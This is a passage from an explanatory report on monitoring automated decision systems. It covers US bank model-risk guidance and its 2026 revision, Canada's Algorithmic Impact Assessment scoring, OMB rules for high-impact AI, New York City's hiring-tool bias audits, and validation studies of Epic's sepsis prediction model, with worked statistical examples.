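Monitoring includes tracking *overrides*, cases in which staff reject or change a model's recommendation. If loan officers often override a credit score and their decisions turn out better than the model's, the model probably needs revision. Monitoring also includes *benchmarking*, which compares a model's inputs and outputs with those of an alternative, such as a credit bureau's score. A large difference warrants investigation but doesn't prove that the bank's model is wrong. Close agreement can also be misleading, for example if both models were trained on data from the same unusually good years.

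*Outcomes analysis* compares a model's predictions with what happened. Its best-known form is *back-testing*, in which a bank tests forecasts against outcomes from a period that the developers did not use to build the model. The observation period has to match the forecast period, so a prediction about the next twelve months needs twelve months of results.

The agencies also wanted "effective challenge", meaning criticism from informed people with the incentives, competence and influence to get a model changed. They did not rely on the model's users for this, because a loan officer who earns a bonus for each loan, for example, is unlikely to complain about a model that approves too many. The guidance therefore generally assigned validation to people with no stake in the result, while holding the model's owner, usually in the business unit, accountable for its use and performance. Risk-control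 staff could restrict a model's use, and internal auditors checked whether validations happened on time.

### A credit score checked at two speeds

Suppose a bank receives 10,000 applications a month for personal loans and sorts the applicants into five bands by credit score. When the developers built the model, each band held 20% of applicants. The bank can measure how far this month's applicants differ from that pattern with the *population stability index* (PSI):

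PSI = Σ (aᵢ − eᵢ) × ln(aᵢ/eᵢ)

Here eᵢ is the share of applicants in band i when the developers built the model, aᵢ is the share this month, and the sum runs over all the bands. A band adds nothing if its share is unchanged and a positive amount if its share has risen or fallen.

| Score band | Share at development | Share this month | Contribution to PSI |
|---|---|---|---|
| Lowest | 20% | 30% | 0.041 |
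| Second-lowest | 20% | 25% | 0.011 |
| Middle | 20% | 20% | 0 |
| Second-highest | 20% | 15% | 0.014 |
| Highest | 20% | 10% | 0.069 |
| Total | 100% | 100% | 0.135 |

Analysts usually treat a PSI below 0.10 as little change, 0.10 to 0.25 as a shift worth investigating, and anything above 0.25 as a major shift. These thresholds are rules of thumb, not regulatory limits. An analyst who sees a PSI of 0.135 should look for the cause. A new advertising campaign may have attracted weaker applicants, or a credit bureau may have changed its data format.

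The bank can calculate the index every month because it needs only the scores, which exist as soon as people apply. But the index does not directly measure whether the scores are right. If the advertising campaign did attract weaker applicants, the model correctly gave them lower scores. If a recession doubled every borrower's chance of default without changing anyone's score, the index would stay at zero even though the predictions had become badly wrong.

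The bank has to wait to find out whether the predictions are right. Suppose it refuses the lowest band and lends to the other 7,000 applicants. The model predicts the chance that a borrower will fall 90 days behind within twelve months. If the first payment is due after one month, no loan can count as a default until month four, and a borrower who loses a job in month six will look sound until the job loss. The bank can't finish counting defaults until the last of the month's loans is a year old.

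| Score band | Loans | Predicted defaults | Actual defaults |
|---|---|---|---|
| Second-lowest | 2,500 | 150 | 210 |
| Middle | 2,000 | 60 | 78 |
| Second-highest | 1,500 | 30 | 32 |
| Highest | 1,000 | 10 | 10 |
| Total | 7,000 | 250 | 330 |

If borrowers defaulted independently, the total would fall between about 220 and 280 in 95% of cases, and 330 is well outside that range. But borrowers share the same economy, so the true range is wider, and the bank should check whether other lenders had an equally bad year.

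The model still ranks borrowers well, since the default rate climbs steadily from 1% in the highest band to 8.4% in the second-lowest. However, its predicted rates for the weaker bands are no longer accurate. The FDIC's text separates tests of ranking from tests of absolute accuracy for this reason. The bank could probably recalibrate the predicted rates without building a new model, though it might also decide to stop lending to the second-lowest band.

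By the time the bank learns this, it may have made another 84,000 loans with the same model. After the first year, a new month's loans mature every month, so the bank can repeat the comparison monthly, but each comparison covers loans made a year earlier. More frequent checks would therefore barely help. On average, a monthly comparison would find a fault about 12.5 months after it began, and a weekly one after about 12.1 months. In the interval formula from the worked example, the one-year delay adds a fixed amount of harm per fault, however short the interval.

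The bank can reduce that harm by lending less through a new model at first, or by using earlier signals. It could count missed first payments, or loans that are 30 days late in month three, and compare the results with those for earlier loans at the same age. The 2011 guidance recommended "early warning" metrics like these for models with long forecast horizons, but to complement back-testing, not replace it. Early signals are imperfect predictors of default because some borrowers miss a payment and recover, while others default only later.

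Neither check covers the 3,000 applicants whom the bank refused. Some of them would have repaid, but the bank never finds out, just as the benefits office never learns about most of its wrongful refusals. The bank could look up how they repaid other lenders, or accept some bad loans by lending to a small random sample of people below the cut-off to see who repays.

### What replaced it in April 2026

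On 17 April 2026 the three agencies replaced the 2011 guidance with a shorter text, which the Federal Reserve calls SR 26-2 and the OCC calls Bulletin 2026-13. The Federal Reserve's *Revised Guidance on Model Risk Management* (2026) divides materiality into exposure and purpose. *Exposure* is how significant a model's output is to business decisions, which a bank can measure by, for example, the size of the loan portfolio. *Purpose* is what the model is for, which a bank judges qualitatively. Models used to meet regulatory requirements or manage financial risk generally rank higher.

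Either part can justify closer oversight. A score that governs $20 billion of lending would be material on exposure alone, while a model that chooses who receives a marketing letter might be immaterial on both parts. The bank may need only to list an immaterial model, monitor its performance and watch for conditions that would make it material.

| Subject | 2011 guidance | 2026 guidance |
|---|---|---|
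| Monitoring frequency | Depends on the model, new data or methods, and the size of the risk | Depends on the model, new data or methods, and materiality |
| Periodic review | At least once a year | No stated minimum |
| Benchmarking | A standard part of monitoring | One possible way to assess a model's design |
| Independence | Reviewers generally have no role in developing or using the model | Reviewers need enough independence to be objective; rigour matters more than organisational structure |
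| Responsibilities | Detailed duties for the board, managers, model owners, control staff and auditors | Named individuals for key activities, with few prescribed duties |

The rule on monitoring frequency has barely changed and was never precise, but the new guidance drops the annual minimum and much of the practical detail. Orrick's *Agencies Overhaul Model Risk Management Guidance for Banks* (2026), a law firm's comparison of the two texts, lists early-warning metrics, the analysis of overrides and specific benchmarking procedures among the omissions. Banks may still use all of these, and lenders still need early-warning metrics because their loans take as long to mature as before.

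Materiality depends on what relies on the model, so unlike residual risk, it does not fall when a bank adds a safeguard. The guidance uses the term "inherent risk" for a model's complexity, assumptions and data quality, rather than for the harm it could do without safeguards. The advantage of grading by materiality is that a bank cannot justify fewer checks merely by assuming that loan officers catch the model's mistakes. The disadvantage is that a bank gets no credit in the grade for excellent, well-tested safeguards.

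The grade also reflects the bank's interests more than the customer's. The 2026 text defines model risk as the potential for adverse *financial* consequences. When a model wrongly refuses a good borrower, the bank loses a little interest, but the borrower may lose the chance to repair a car and keep a job. A model for a small loan programme could be immaterial to the bank and very important to applicants. Lending-discrimination law applies whatever the grade, but materiality alone is a poor guide to how closely a bank should measure harm to the people it refuses.

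### The case for flexibility

The agencies had already begun to loosen the timetable for smaller banks. The OCC's *Model Risk Management* (2025), an October bulletin for community banks with up to $30 billion in assets, said they did not have to validate their models every year. Some people had read the "fixed interval" in the 2011 guidance as a year, so even small banks with simple models had carried out full annual validations or set up their own modelling teams. The OCC promised not to criticise a bank solely for the frequency or scope of validation if the bank had reasonably based both on its risks and its use of models.

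According to the OCC's *Model Risk Management* (2026), the bulletin that introduced the 2026 guidance, the guidance contains no enforceable standards, and supervisors will not criticise a bank for failing to comply with it. Banks can therefore depart from the guidance, but they still have to manage model risk, because a footnote preserves the agencies' power to act against violations of law, or against unsafe or unsound practices that result from managing that risk poorly. The agencies expect the guidance to be most relevant to banks with more than $30 billion in assets, though it may also matter to smaller banks with many complex models or unusual activities.

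In announcing the change, the OCC (2026) said it wanted to reduce unnecessary burden and base examinations on risk. This is a good argument about timetables, because under the interval formula a yearly check would be right for some models and too rare or too frequent for others. Standard metrics can also work poorly for small banks. If a bank with 100 applications a month sorts them into ten equal bands, its PSI will exceed 0.10 in more than a third of months by chance.

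But the OCC's 2025 bulletin gives no figures for what the extra validations cost or how many faults they found, so it is hard to tell how much of the work was wasted. An annual minimum also helps catch models wrongly graded as unimportant, because somebody has to look at them again. A bank that drops the minimum should probably still review its grades briefly each year, even if it validates many models less often.

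### Generative and agentic AI

The sharper dispute is over the 2026 guidance's exclusion of generative AI, which produces text and other content, and agentic AI, which can take actions such as starting a payment. The agencies called both "novel and rapidly evolving" and left each bank to choose suitable controls through its general risk management. Other AI remains in scope, so the guidance covers a machine-learning credit score but not a generative chatbot that discusses loans with the same customers.

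The OCC previously took a broader approach. Its examiners' handbook, *Model Risk Management* (2021), stated that AI risk management should match the risk of the function the AI supports, whether or not the AI counts as a model. The OCC withdrew the handbook in April 2026 with the rest of the old guidance.

The American Bankers Association welcomed the new guidance, saying it makes room for responsible innovation. American Banker's article accepts that applying the 2011 guidance rigidly to large language models was slowing careful deployment, but objects that the agencies removed the old framework without replacing it. It also points out that the old guidance covered individual models with named owners, whereas agents may pass their outputs to one another, so that one agent's error becomes the next one's input. Someone monitoring a single agent might not see where the error began.

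The agencies said in April that they would soon ask banks for information about their use of AI, including generative and agentic systems. The ABA Banking Journal's *Agencies Seek Information on Banks’ Use of AI, Machine Learning* (2021) reported a similar request in March 2021. In July 2026, *Model Risk Management Guidance SR 26-2 in the Era of AI* (2026), from the consulting firm CRA, still described the new request as planned.

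*Bank Regulators Probe Industry Use of AI* (PYMNTS, 2026), citing Reuters, reported in June that examiners had meanwhile begun asking about AI during routine examinations. *State bank examiners get a playbook for inspecting AI* (Pape, 2026) reports that in September the umbrella group for state regulators, whose members supervise about 79% of US banks, published questions, document lists and risk tiers for examiners.

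On 4 November the OCC issued *Super Intelligence* (2026), a framework for its examiners that uses the title phrase as a new name for AI. It fills part of the gap because it applies mainly to generative and agentic systems. The OCC (2026) suggests that controls could become stricter as the potential consequences of failure grow, regardless of how advanced the technology is. For instance, a simple rules-based agent that can start transactions could be riskier than a sophisticated model that only helps staff with drafts.

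The framework suggests fitting monitoring metrics and thresholds to a system's consequences, autonomy, expected variability and rate of change, according to Morrison Foerster's *OCC Issues Supervisory Framework for Bank Use of Super Intelligence* (2026). Banks may need to monitor both average performance and rare events that could cause serious harm. Including rate of change is useful for systems that suppliers update often. But the framework sets no expectations for banks, and a bank still has to work out for itself whether to test its payment agent weekly or quarterly.

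Unlike materiality, the OCC's suggested classification can take account of human oversight, which brings it closer to residual risk. But this also means that a rating can become too low if the oversight stops working. A bank that gives a payment agent a lower rating because an employee approves every transaction therefore needs to test that approval step with drills like those at the benefits office.

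## Automated decisions under Canadian, US federal and New York City rules

US bank regulators leave each bank to judge how important a model is. Canada's federal government grades systems in much more detail. Its departments answer about 100 questions on each automated decision system, and the answers place the system on one of four levels. US federal agencies sort their AI into only two groups, high-impact and everything else. New York City doesn't grade risk and requires the same yearly measurement for every hiring tool its law covers. None of the Canadian, US federal agency or New York City rules ties monitoring frequency to residual risk.

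### How Canada scores a system

The Treasury Board of Canada Secretariat's *Directive on Automated Decision-Making* applies to systems that federal institutions use to make administrative decisions about people, such as approving a visa or recalculating a benefit, or to make assessments that feed into those decisions. New systems have had to comply since April 2020. Before deploying one, a department must complete and publish an Algorithmic Impact Assessment, a questionnaire that produces a score.

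The current version of the Treasury Board of Canada Secretariat's *Algorithmic Impact Assessment tool* has 65 questions about risk and 41 about mitigation. Departments answer them at the start of the design phase and again before launch, in case the finished system differs from the plan. The risk answers add up to a *raw impact score* of at most 169 points.

| Risk area | Maximum points |
|---|---|
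| Data | 55 |
| Impact on people and the environment | 52 |
| Project | 22 |
| System | 17 |
| Algorithm | 15 |
| Type of decision | 8 |

The Government of Canada's *Text changes to the Algorithmic Impact Assessment tool* (2025) gives the wording of the tool's questions. Departments state, for example, how hard the effects of a decision would be to reverse, what share of clients the system will handle, and how badly someone could be hurt by being wrongly included or overlooked. If the algorithm will keep learning in use, they also state whether they can monitor the changes.

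The other 41 answers add up to a *mitigation score* of at most 77 points, for consultation and for safeguards such as audit trails, appeals and privacy protection. If the mitigation score is at least 80% of its maximum (currently at least 62 points), the department takes 15% off the raw score. Otherwise the raw score stands. Earlier versions included the same deduction.

The resulting *current score*, as a percentage of 169, determines the level:

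| Level | Impact | Score |
|---|---|---|
| I | Little or none | 0% to 25% |
| II | Moderate | 26% to 50% |
| III | High | 51% to 75% |
| IV | Very high | 76% to 100% |

The level therefore mostly reflects inherent risk, with a small credit for safeguards. The deduction can lower a system by one level at most, and only when the raw score is a little above a boundary (roughly 43 to 49, 85 to 99, or 127 to 149 under the current maximums). This small effect limits the damage if a department overrates its safeguards, which is the main danger with ratings of residual risk.

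The deduction for mitigation is also all or nothing. Under an earlier version of the Treasury Board of Canada Secretariat's *Algorithmic Impact Assessment tool*, the maximums were 126 raw points and 46 mitigation points, and the deduction required 37 mitigation points. IRCC (2023), the federal immigration department, gave a tool for sorting work permit applications 52 raw points and 35 mitigation points. The tool missed the deduction by two points, so its score stayed at 52. Public Services and Procurement Canada, the government's purchasing department, gave another system a higher raw score of 54, but the system had 37 mitigation points, so its current score fell to 46. Both ended up in Level II, but for a system near a boundary, two mitigation points could decide the level.

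A department that doesn't know the answer to a question must choose the option with the lowest score. This is cautious for mitigation questions, because an unknown safeguard earns no points. It seems particularly unwise for risk questions, because a department that knows little about its system can get a lower risk score than one that has investigated and found problems. Some of the newer questions offer "unsure" as an answer, which at least records that the department doesn't know. A safer rule would give an unknown risk the highest score until somebody investigates it.

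### An employment insurance model, point by point

Employment and Social Development Canada's *Algorithmic Impact Assessment Results* show how the scoring works in practice. The department pays unemployment benefits, and new information about a claim, such as a late record from an employer, can require it to recalculate what the claimant was owed. The department has faced about 300,000 recalculations a year since 2013, and over 1.7 million during the pandemic. To reduce the backlog, it trained a model on past claims to predict whether a recalculation would raise the benefit, lower it or leave it unchanged. The program could then close the "no change" cases and send officers the rest.

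The department used version 0.10.0 of the questionnaire, and the answers produced 30 raw points:

| Subject | Points | Where they came from |
|---|---|---|
| Reasons for automation | 2 | Without the system, service would be slow or inefficient |
| Type of decision | 1 | Social assistance |
| Impact | 9 | 2 for partial automation, and 1 each for reversibility, duration and five kinds of impact |
| Data | 18 | 4 each for using personal information, using several data sources and connecting to other IT systems, and 6 from other answers |
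| Total | 30 | |

The mitigation answers produced 29 out of 46 points, or 63%, which was too low for a deduction. The department got two points for letting staff override the system, for example, and one for logging those overrides. It got none for capturing users' feedback or for producing reasons for a decision, because the system did neither. The current score was 30 out of 126, or 24%, which put the model in Level I, three points short of Level II.

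Most of the score came from the data section. Connecting to other IT systems added four points, while the effect on claimants' economic interests added one, the score for "little to no impact". The department also answered that its clients were not particularly vulnerable and that the stakes were not very high. Both answers are debatable when the clients have recently lost a job, though many of these recalculations probably involve small sums.

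Employment and Social Development Canada reported that the model was 90% accurate in picking out claims that need no change. This could mean that 90% of the claims the model labels "no change" really need none, in which case closing 100,000 of them would include 10,000 mistakes, some of them underpayments. It could also mean that the model finds 90% of all the claims that need no change, in which case the figure doesn't show how many of the closed claims were mistakes. The most important number is the share of closed claims on which the claimant was owed more money, an outcome the department described as the worst case.

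The department planned two safeguards against this error. Officers would recalculate a claim if the claimant asked about it, and agents would check a random sample of the "no change" claims by hand. The random sample is the better safeguard, because claimants are unlikely to notice the error. To show that fewer than 1% of closed claims were underpaid, agents would have to check about 300 of them and find no underpayments, by the rule of three from the worked example. The assessment doesn't give the sample's size or how often agents would draw one, and a Level I rating doesn't require a department to publish either.

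Scores from different versions of the questionnaire are hard to compare. Another assessment of an employment insurance backlog project, also published as the Government of Canada's *Algorithmic Impact Assessment Results*, had 27 raw points but was rated Level II. With a maximum of 126 points, 27 would be Level I, so that assessment probably used a different version. Anyone tracking whether a department's systems have become riskier would need to check which version produced each score.

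### Which duties rise with the level

The main duties in the directive, as it stood before amendments in June 2025, were as follows:

| Duty | Level I | Level II | Level III | Level IV |
|---|---|---|---|---|
| Expert review | None | One expert | One expert | Two experts |
| Notice to clients | None | Plain-language notice | Notice and published details | Notice and published details |
| Final decision | May be automated | May be automated | A person decides | A person decides |
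| Staff training | None | Documentation | Documentation and courses | Recurring courses, with proof of completion |
| Approval to operate | None | None | Head of the department | Treasury Board, a committee of ministers |
| Monitoring of outcomes | On a schedule | On a schedule | On a schedule | On a schedule |

Requirements for reviews, training and approvals get stricter as the level rises, but the monitoring requirement stays the same. Every department must monitor outcomes "on a scheduled basis", and it chooses the schedule. A department could satisfy this wording by checking a Level IV system once every two years and a Level I system every week.

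The June 2025 amendments strengthened testing, monitoring and the accountability of senior officials, according to the Government of Canada's *Progress on AI in government*. Its consultation draft, *Text changes to the Directive on Automated Decision-Making* (2024), proposed that departments record complaints, unexpected impacts and staff overrides of the system, and use these records to find and correct problems. It also proposed some training and notice at Level I. These additions are sensible, especially the override records, but the draft still let departments set the monitoring schedule. The Secretariat's current guidance likewise lists testing and monitoring among the baseline duties that are the same at every level.

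The level does weakly influence how often a department repeats the assessment. The Treasury Board of Canada Secretariat suggests that departments may review it more often if a system is in Level III or IV, handles high volumes, affects many people or works in a fast-changing environment. It also suggests coordinating these reviews with outcome monitoring. These are good criteria, but the guidance attaches no intervals to them. The rules are firmer when a system changes. Departments must review the assessment whenever a system's functionality or scope changes, and the Government of Canada's *Guide on the Scope of the Directive on Automated Decision-Making* calls for a new one after significant modifications. Gradual drift would trigger neither requirement, so departments still need scheduled checks.

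The score cannot justify a precise interval between checks for each level because, like the composite score in the worked example, it lacks the quantities that the interval formula needs. It also gives more weight to data than to impact. Fixed maximum intervals, such as a year for Level I and a month for Level IV, would still be easy to set and useful as a backstop, provided that departments with fast-moving risks checked more often.

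Although the credit for safeguards is small, it can determine whether a person must make the final decision. Suppose a system has 90 raw points, or 53% of the maximum. With 61 mitigation points, it is in Level III and a person must make the final decision. A 62nd point lowers its score to 76.5, or 45%, which puts it in Level II, where the duties in the table would let the department automate the decision entirely. In the older questionnaire, a department could earn a point just by consulting colleagues elsewhere in the federal government. Removing the human decision-maker raises the risk, however, so the department would have to repeat the assessment with its new design, and the extra points for full automation might well put the system back in Level III.

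### What Canadian monitoring can look like

A more recent immigration system has a fairly good monitoring plan despite the open-ended rule. Immigration News Canada's *Canada's New Automation Tool To Fast-Track Study Permit Extensions* (2025) describes the assessment IRCC published in November 2025. The system applies fixed yes-or-no rules to every application from students in Canada to extend a study permit. It can approve a routine applicant's eligibility but cannot refuse anyone or recommend refusal. It sends the remaining files to officers, who also screen every applicant for security and criminality and make the final decision.

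The assessment placed the system in Level II, with 58 raw points and 69 mitigation points. If the maximums were the same as today's, the mitigation deduction would have lowered the score from 34% to 29%, and the system would have been in Level II with or without it.

IRCC plans scheduled audits that compare the system's eligibility decisions with officers' decisions, and will compare error rates between demographic groups. It also keeps the system's rules and analysis from officers so that they rely less on the system. According to the article, a mistake would probably only delay a routine application by sending it to a person. But the system could also approve someone who was not eligible. An officer who notices can overturn that approval, but the officer's remaining task is to check admissibility, not eligibility. The audits therefore need to include approved files to find these mistakes.

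Some systems are never scored. IRCC's *Uses of technology across the department* lists an electronic travel authorisation system that gives some applications final approval without an officer. It has no Algorithmic Impact Assessment because IRCC built it before the requirement existed. Tools that only assign applications to officers generally don't need one either, since they neither make nor recommend a decision. That is reasonable if every officer applies the same standards and has the same amount of time. But if difficult files go to an overworked team, the assignment can affect the outcome, and only comparing outcomes between teams would show it.

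### High-impact AI in US federal agencies

The US Office of Management and Budget (OMB), the White House office that oversees federal agencies' spending and management, uses a much simpler classification. Its memorandum M-25-21, issued in April 2025, defines AI as *high-impact* if its output is a principal basis for a decision or action with a legal, material, binding or significant effect on rights or safety. These include effects on civil rights, on access to housing, credit, jobs and public services, and on health and critical infrastructure. An agency cannot remove a system from the category just by adding human oversight, so the classification reflects inherent risk more closely than Canada's does.

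For every high-impact use, agencies must at least test the system before deployment, assess its impact, monitor it, train its operators, provide human oversight and a way to appeal, and seek feedback from users and the public. Monitoring must include periodic human review and be able to detect unforeseen problems, as well as changes to the system, its data or its context. The impact assessment must include a schedule for reassessment, but the memorandum lets the agency choose the interval.

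M-24-10, the March 2024 memorandum that M-25-21 replaced, required a human review at least once a year and after significant changes. OMB removed this yearly minimum about a year before the bank regulators removed theirs, and the arguments for and against removing it are much the same in both cases.

With only two groups, the line between them matters a great deal. Suppose an agency uses software to recommend which disability claims to refuse, and an official reads each recommendation. All the minimum duties apply if the recommendation is a principal basis for the refusal, but none apply if the agency decides it is just one consideration among several. An official who agrees with the software 98% of the time may be reaching the same conclusions independently or relying on it completely. The agency could find out by having officials decide a random sample of claims without seeing the recommendation,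 but it has little incentive to do this if the result would bring more duties.

An agency's chief AI officer can waive one or more minimum duties for a particular high-impact use after finding in writing that the duty would increase risk overall or create an unacceptable obstacle to critical operations. The agency must report the waiver to OMB and keep it under review. A waiver makes sense for a notice requirement that would help people commit fraud, for example. Waiving the monitoring duty is harder to defend, because monitoring would supply most of the evidence for deciding whether the waiver was still safe. Agencies can also exempt small, time-limited pilots under certain conditions.

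Agencies had a year, until April 2026, to implement the minimum duties, and they must stop using high-impact AI that does not comply. They also publish yearly inventories of how they use AI. An inventory can reveal systems the public did not know about, but it is weak evidence of good monitoring. Agencies fill in their own entries, and an entry may record only that a monitoring process exists, much as a Canadian department gets two points just for allowing overrides. To judge compliance, an auditor would need the monitoring results, the dates of the reviews and a record of what the agency changed in response.

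### New York City's yearly bias audit

Local Law 144 covers automated tools that substantially help employers or employment agencies decide whom to hire or promote for jobs in New York City. The city began enforcing it in July 2023. An employer may not use such a tool unless an independent auditor has tested it for bias within the past year. The employer must also publish a summary of the audit and notify candidates at least ten business days before using the tool. These requirements are the same no matter how many applicants the tool screens.

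The audit centres on the *impact ratio*. For a tool that selects candidates, the auditor divides the selection rate of each group by the rate of the group selected most often:

impact ratio = selection rate of the group / highest selection rate of any group

For a tool that gives scores, the auditor uses the share of each group that scores above the median for the whole sample. The auditor calculates the ratios by sex, by race or ethnicity, and by combinations of the two.

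Suppose a tool screens 1,000 applicants from two ethnic groups, A and B:

| Group | Applicants | Selected | Selection rate | Impact ratio |
|---|---|---|---|---|
| Men in group A | 450 | 198 | 44% | 1.00 |
| Women in group A | 300 | 96 | 32% | 0.73 |
| Men in group B | 150 | 42 | 28% | 0.64 |
| Women in group B | 100 | 24 | 24% | 0.55 |

Overall, 40% of the men and 30% of the women are selected, so the impact ratio for women is 0.75. The ratio for group B as a whole is 0.67. Women in group B have a ratio of only 0.55, which neither broader comparison reveals. Requiring ratios for these combinations is one of the best features of the New York City law, and neither the Canadian nor the US federal rule prescribes such a specific metric.

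Under the four-fifths rule, US employment regulators have long treated a ratio below 0.80 as a sign of possible discrimination, but Local Law 144 sets no minimum ratio. An employer can publish a ratio of 0.55 and keep using the tool, although this might help an applicant sue under other laws.

### What the yearly audit catches and misses

A yearly audit works well for a stable tool that consistently favours one group, because the bias would appear in every audit and monthly checks would add little. It is much less suited to detecting a sudden change. Suppose a tool selects 40% of men and 36% of women for eleven months, a ratio of 0.90, and then an update cuts the rate for women to 20%. If equal numbers apply each month, the rate for women over the whole year is 34.7% and the ratio is 0.87, which looks fine even though the ratio in the final month was 0.50. The law does not require a new audit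 after an update.

A small employer's impact ratio can fall below 0.80 by chance alone. If a tool assesses 20 men and 20 women, and every candidate has the same 30% chance of selection, this will happen about 62% of the time. The city's rules reduce this problem by letting employers pool their data in one audit, but a pooled audit can hide a problem at one employer, such as job requirements that interact badly with the tool.

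The ratio also measures only one kind of harm. A tool that picks candidates at random would have an impact ratio close to 1, although it would be useless for finding good employees and unfair to the people who deserved the job. A low ratio could reflect a real difference in relevant experience, so it is a reason to investigate but doesn't prove discrimination. The required categories leave out age and disability, so an audit that fully complied with the law would not detect the problem if applicants with speech impairments did badly in an automated video interview every time.

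### How many employers comply

Wright, Muenster, Vecchione and colleagues (*Null Compliance*, 2024) had 155 students search the websites of 391 employers for the required documents, as a job applicant might. The students found audit reports from 18 employers (about 5%) and notices to candidates from 13 (about 3%).

These figures don't show that 95% of the employers broke the law. Some of them presumably used no automated hiring tools. Others may have considered their tools outside the law because a recruiter made the final choice and the tool did not "substantially" assist. Employers make that judgement themselves and don't have to publish it. Wright and colleagues call this "null compliance", meaning that an outsider cannot tell whether an employer is breaking the law or is not covered by it.

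Groves, Metcalf and colleagues interviewed 16 experts and practitioners, including auditors, for *Auditing Work* (2024). They concluded that the law left key terms unclear, including which tools it covers and who counts as an independent auditor. Auditors, vendors and employers then settled these questions in practice. Sixteen interviews cannot show how common each problem is, but they help explain why the students found so few audits.

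In an audit published in December 2025, the New York State Comptroller examined how the city's Department of Consumer and Worker Protection enforces the law. The department relied mainly on complaints and had received only two about hiring tools between July 2023 and June 2025. When the auditors placed test calls to the city's 311 helpline, 75% did not reach the department properly. The department had reviewed 32 companies and found one case of noncompliance. The auditors reviewed the same companies and found at least 17 potential cases.

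The last comparison is the most informative, because both reviews covered the same companies. The auditors' cases were only "potential" violations, but a difference of 17 to one suggests that the department was missing a lot. The number of complaints was unlikely to be a good measure, because a rejected applicant usually doesn't know that software was involved, let alone that women in the same ethnic group got through at half the rate of men.

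### The case for a simple rule

Despite this record, the New York approach has advantages. Every auditor calculates the same ratio, and nobody can avoid the audit by scoring a tool two points lower. The public can also, in principle, check compliance without seeing an employer's internal records. The students could examine 391 employers because the law requires employers to publish their audit results on a website. Researchers studying whether Canadian departments monitor often enough would first have to define "often enough" for each system.

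The main problem with New York's law is deciding which tools it covers, and grading tools by risk would not fix that. It might make matters worse, since employers could then judge both coverage and risk in their own favour. A better remedy would be to require every large employer to publish a list of its hiring software, with a reason for each tool it considers exempt. The city could then investigate doubtful exemptions, and researchers could calculate a real compliance rate.

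A yearly audit could also remain the minimum, with more frequent checks for riskier tools. An employer that screens 50,000 applicants a year could calculate the impact ratio every month with little extra work, because it already holds the selection data, and could run a new audit after each major update to the tool. Small employers could keep the yearly audit, since checking 40 applicants more often would mostly produce false alarms.

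## Sepsis alerts and medical devices

Sepsis is an extreme response to infection in which the body damages its own organs. About one in three patients who die in US hospitals has it, and prompt treatment can save lives. The early symptoms are vague, so many hospitals use software that scans patients' records and alerts staff when someone seems at risk. A missed case can be fatal, but staff learn to ignore the alerts if too many are false. Researchers have repeatedly tested one of these tools, the Epic Sepsis Model, and their results vary widely depending on what they measured and when.

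### The first version and the 2021 test

Epic Systems, whose patient-record software runs in more than half of US hospitals, released the model in 2018. Every 15 minutes, it calculated a sepsis risk score from each patient's record. Hundreds of hospitals adopted it, and staff received an alert when a score passed the hospital's threshold.

In 2021, researchers at Michigan Medicine, the University of Michigan's health system, published a test covering 38,455 hospital stays from late 2018 to late 2019. They used a score threshold of 6 and excluded scores calculated after a clinician had acted.

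| | Sepsis | No sepsis | Total |
|---|---|---|---|
| Alert | 843 | 6,128 | 6,971 |
| No alert | 1,709 | 29,775 | 31,484 |
| Total | 2,552 | 35,903 | 38,455 |

The model missed 67% of the sepsis cases. It flagged 18% of all stays, and only 12% of the flagged patients had sepsis, so staff would have had to examine eight flagged patients to find one case. Many of the correct alerts were redundant, since the model flagged only 183 septic patients (7% of all those with sepsis) whom clinicians had not treated promptly.

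Researchers usually use the *AUROC*, the area under the receiver operating characteristic curve, to summarise how well a model separates patients with sepsis from those without it. It is the probability that a randomly chosen patient with sepsis has a higher score than a randomly chosen patient without it. Random guessing gets 0.5 and a perfect model gets 1. Epic had reported 0.76 to 0.83, but the Michigan researchers found 0.63. *A Systematic Review and Meta-analysis of Externally Validated Epic Clinical Decision Support Tools* later pooled three outside studies and found 0.65.

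Much of the gap came from the definition of sepsis. According to the University of Michigan's *Popular sepsis prediction tool less accurate than claimed*, Epic had identified cases from billing codes and dated their onset to when a clinician intervened. Epic disputed the study. Karandeep Singh, one of the researchers, accepted that Epic's analysis was not wrong under its own definition, but thought that definition had little clinical use because clinicians miss sepsis too.

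A second Michigan study, described in University of Michigan's *Widely used AI tool for early sepsis detection may be cribbing doctors' suspicions* (2024), tested how much the model depended on clinicians' suspicions, using data from 77,000 hospitalised adults. The model ranked patients correctly 87% of the time when the researchers used scores from the whole stay. This fell to 62% for scores from before the patient met the criteria for sepsis, and to 53% for scores from before anyone had ordered a blood culture. A hospital that checked only the whole-stay figure would have overestimated the tool's ability to detect sepsis early. The model had apparently learned to recognise patients whom doctors were already testing and treating.

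### What changed in the second version

Epic released a second version in 2022. It uses a different statistical method and a clinical definition of sepsis, and hospitals can retrain it on their own patients. By August 2025, 95 health organisations with 731 hospitals were using it, but more than 100 organisations still used the original.

Wong, Currey and colleagues (2026), in *Multicenter Prospective Validation of an Updated Proprietary Sepsis Prediction Model*, compared the two versions on 227,091 hospital visits in four US health systems. The new version's AUROC ranged from 0.82 to 0.92, compared with 0.65 to 0.84 for the old one. It was still 0.80 to 0.90 when they counted only scores from before clinicians showed signs of suspecting sepsis, such as ordering antibiotics. The new version is an improvement, and the 2021 figures no longer describe the current product.

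But the comparison left out some of the earliest cases. The new version can't give a reliable score in the first hour without a blood count, so the researchers excluded patients who met the sepsis criteria before having a blood count. These patients made up 10% to 30% of sepsis cases, depending on the health system.

Measured accuracy also depends on which patients are included. Dutta, McMurry and colleagues (2026), in *Performance of a Sepsis Prediction Model Across Different Sepsis Definitions*, ran the new version at Mass General Brigham, a group of hospitals in the Boston area, without showing the scores to staff. The AUROC was 0.85, 0.89 or 0.94 under three common definitions of sepsis. The 0.89 figure covers all patients, including the two-thirds who went home from the emergency department. Under the same definition, the AUROC was 0.75 among patients admitted through that department.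 Septic patients are much easier to distinguish from people with minor problems, such as a sprained ankle, than from other patients ill enough to be admitted.

Measured performance also depends on whether researchers assess patients or individual scores. *Patient Versus Prediction-Level Evaluation of a Dynamic Clinical Prediction Model of Sepsis* (Tuttle, Maas and colleagues, 2026) reports both for 31,951 stays at three other hospitals in the Boston area. When the researchers took one peak score per patient, the AUROC was 0.86 and there were six false alerts for each true one. When they checked at each hour whether sepsis followed within the next eight hours, the AUROC fell to 0.62 and there were 24 false alerts for each true one. The second method is closer to what a nurse experiences during a shift. These hospitals had not retrained the model on their own patients, which probably made the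 results worse.

### Four measurements at different speeds

Even together, these figures don't show whether the alerts help anyone. A hospital needs to measure alert volume, staff response, accuracy and patient outcomes separately, because one can be good while another is bad. Some also take much longer to measure than others. The intervals below seem reasonable for a large hospital, though no regulator sets them.

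| Measurement | When the data arrive | Interval |
|---|---|---|
| Alerts per ward and per nurse | Immediately | Daily, with an alarm for sudden jumps |
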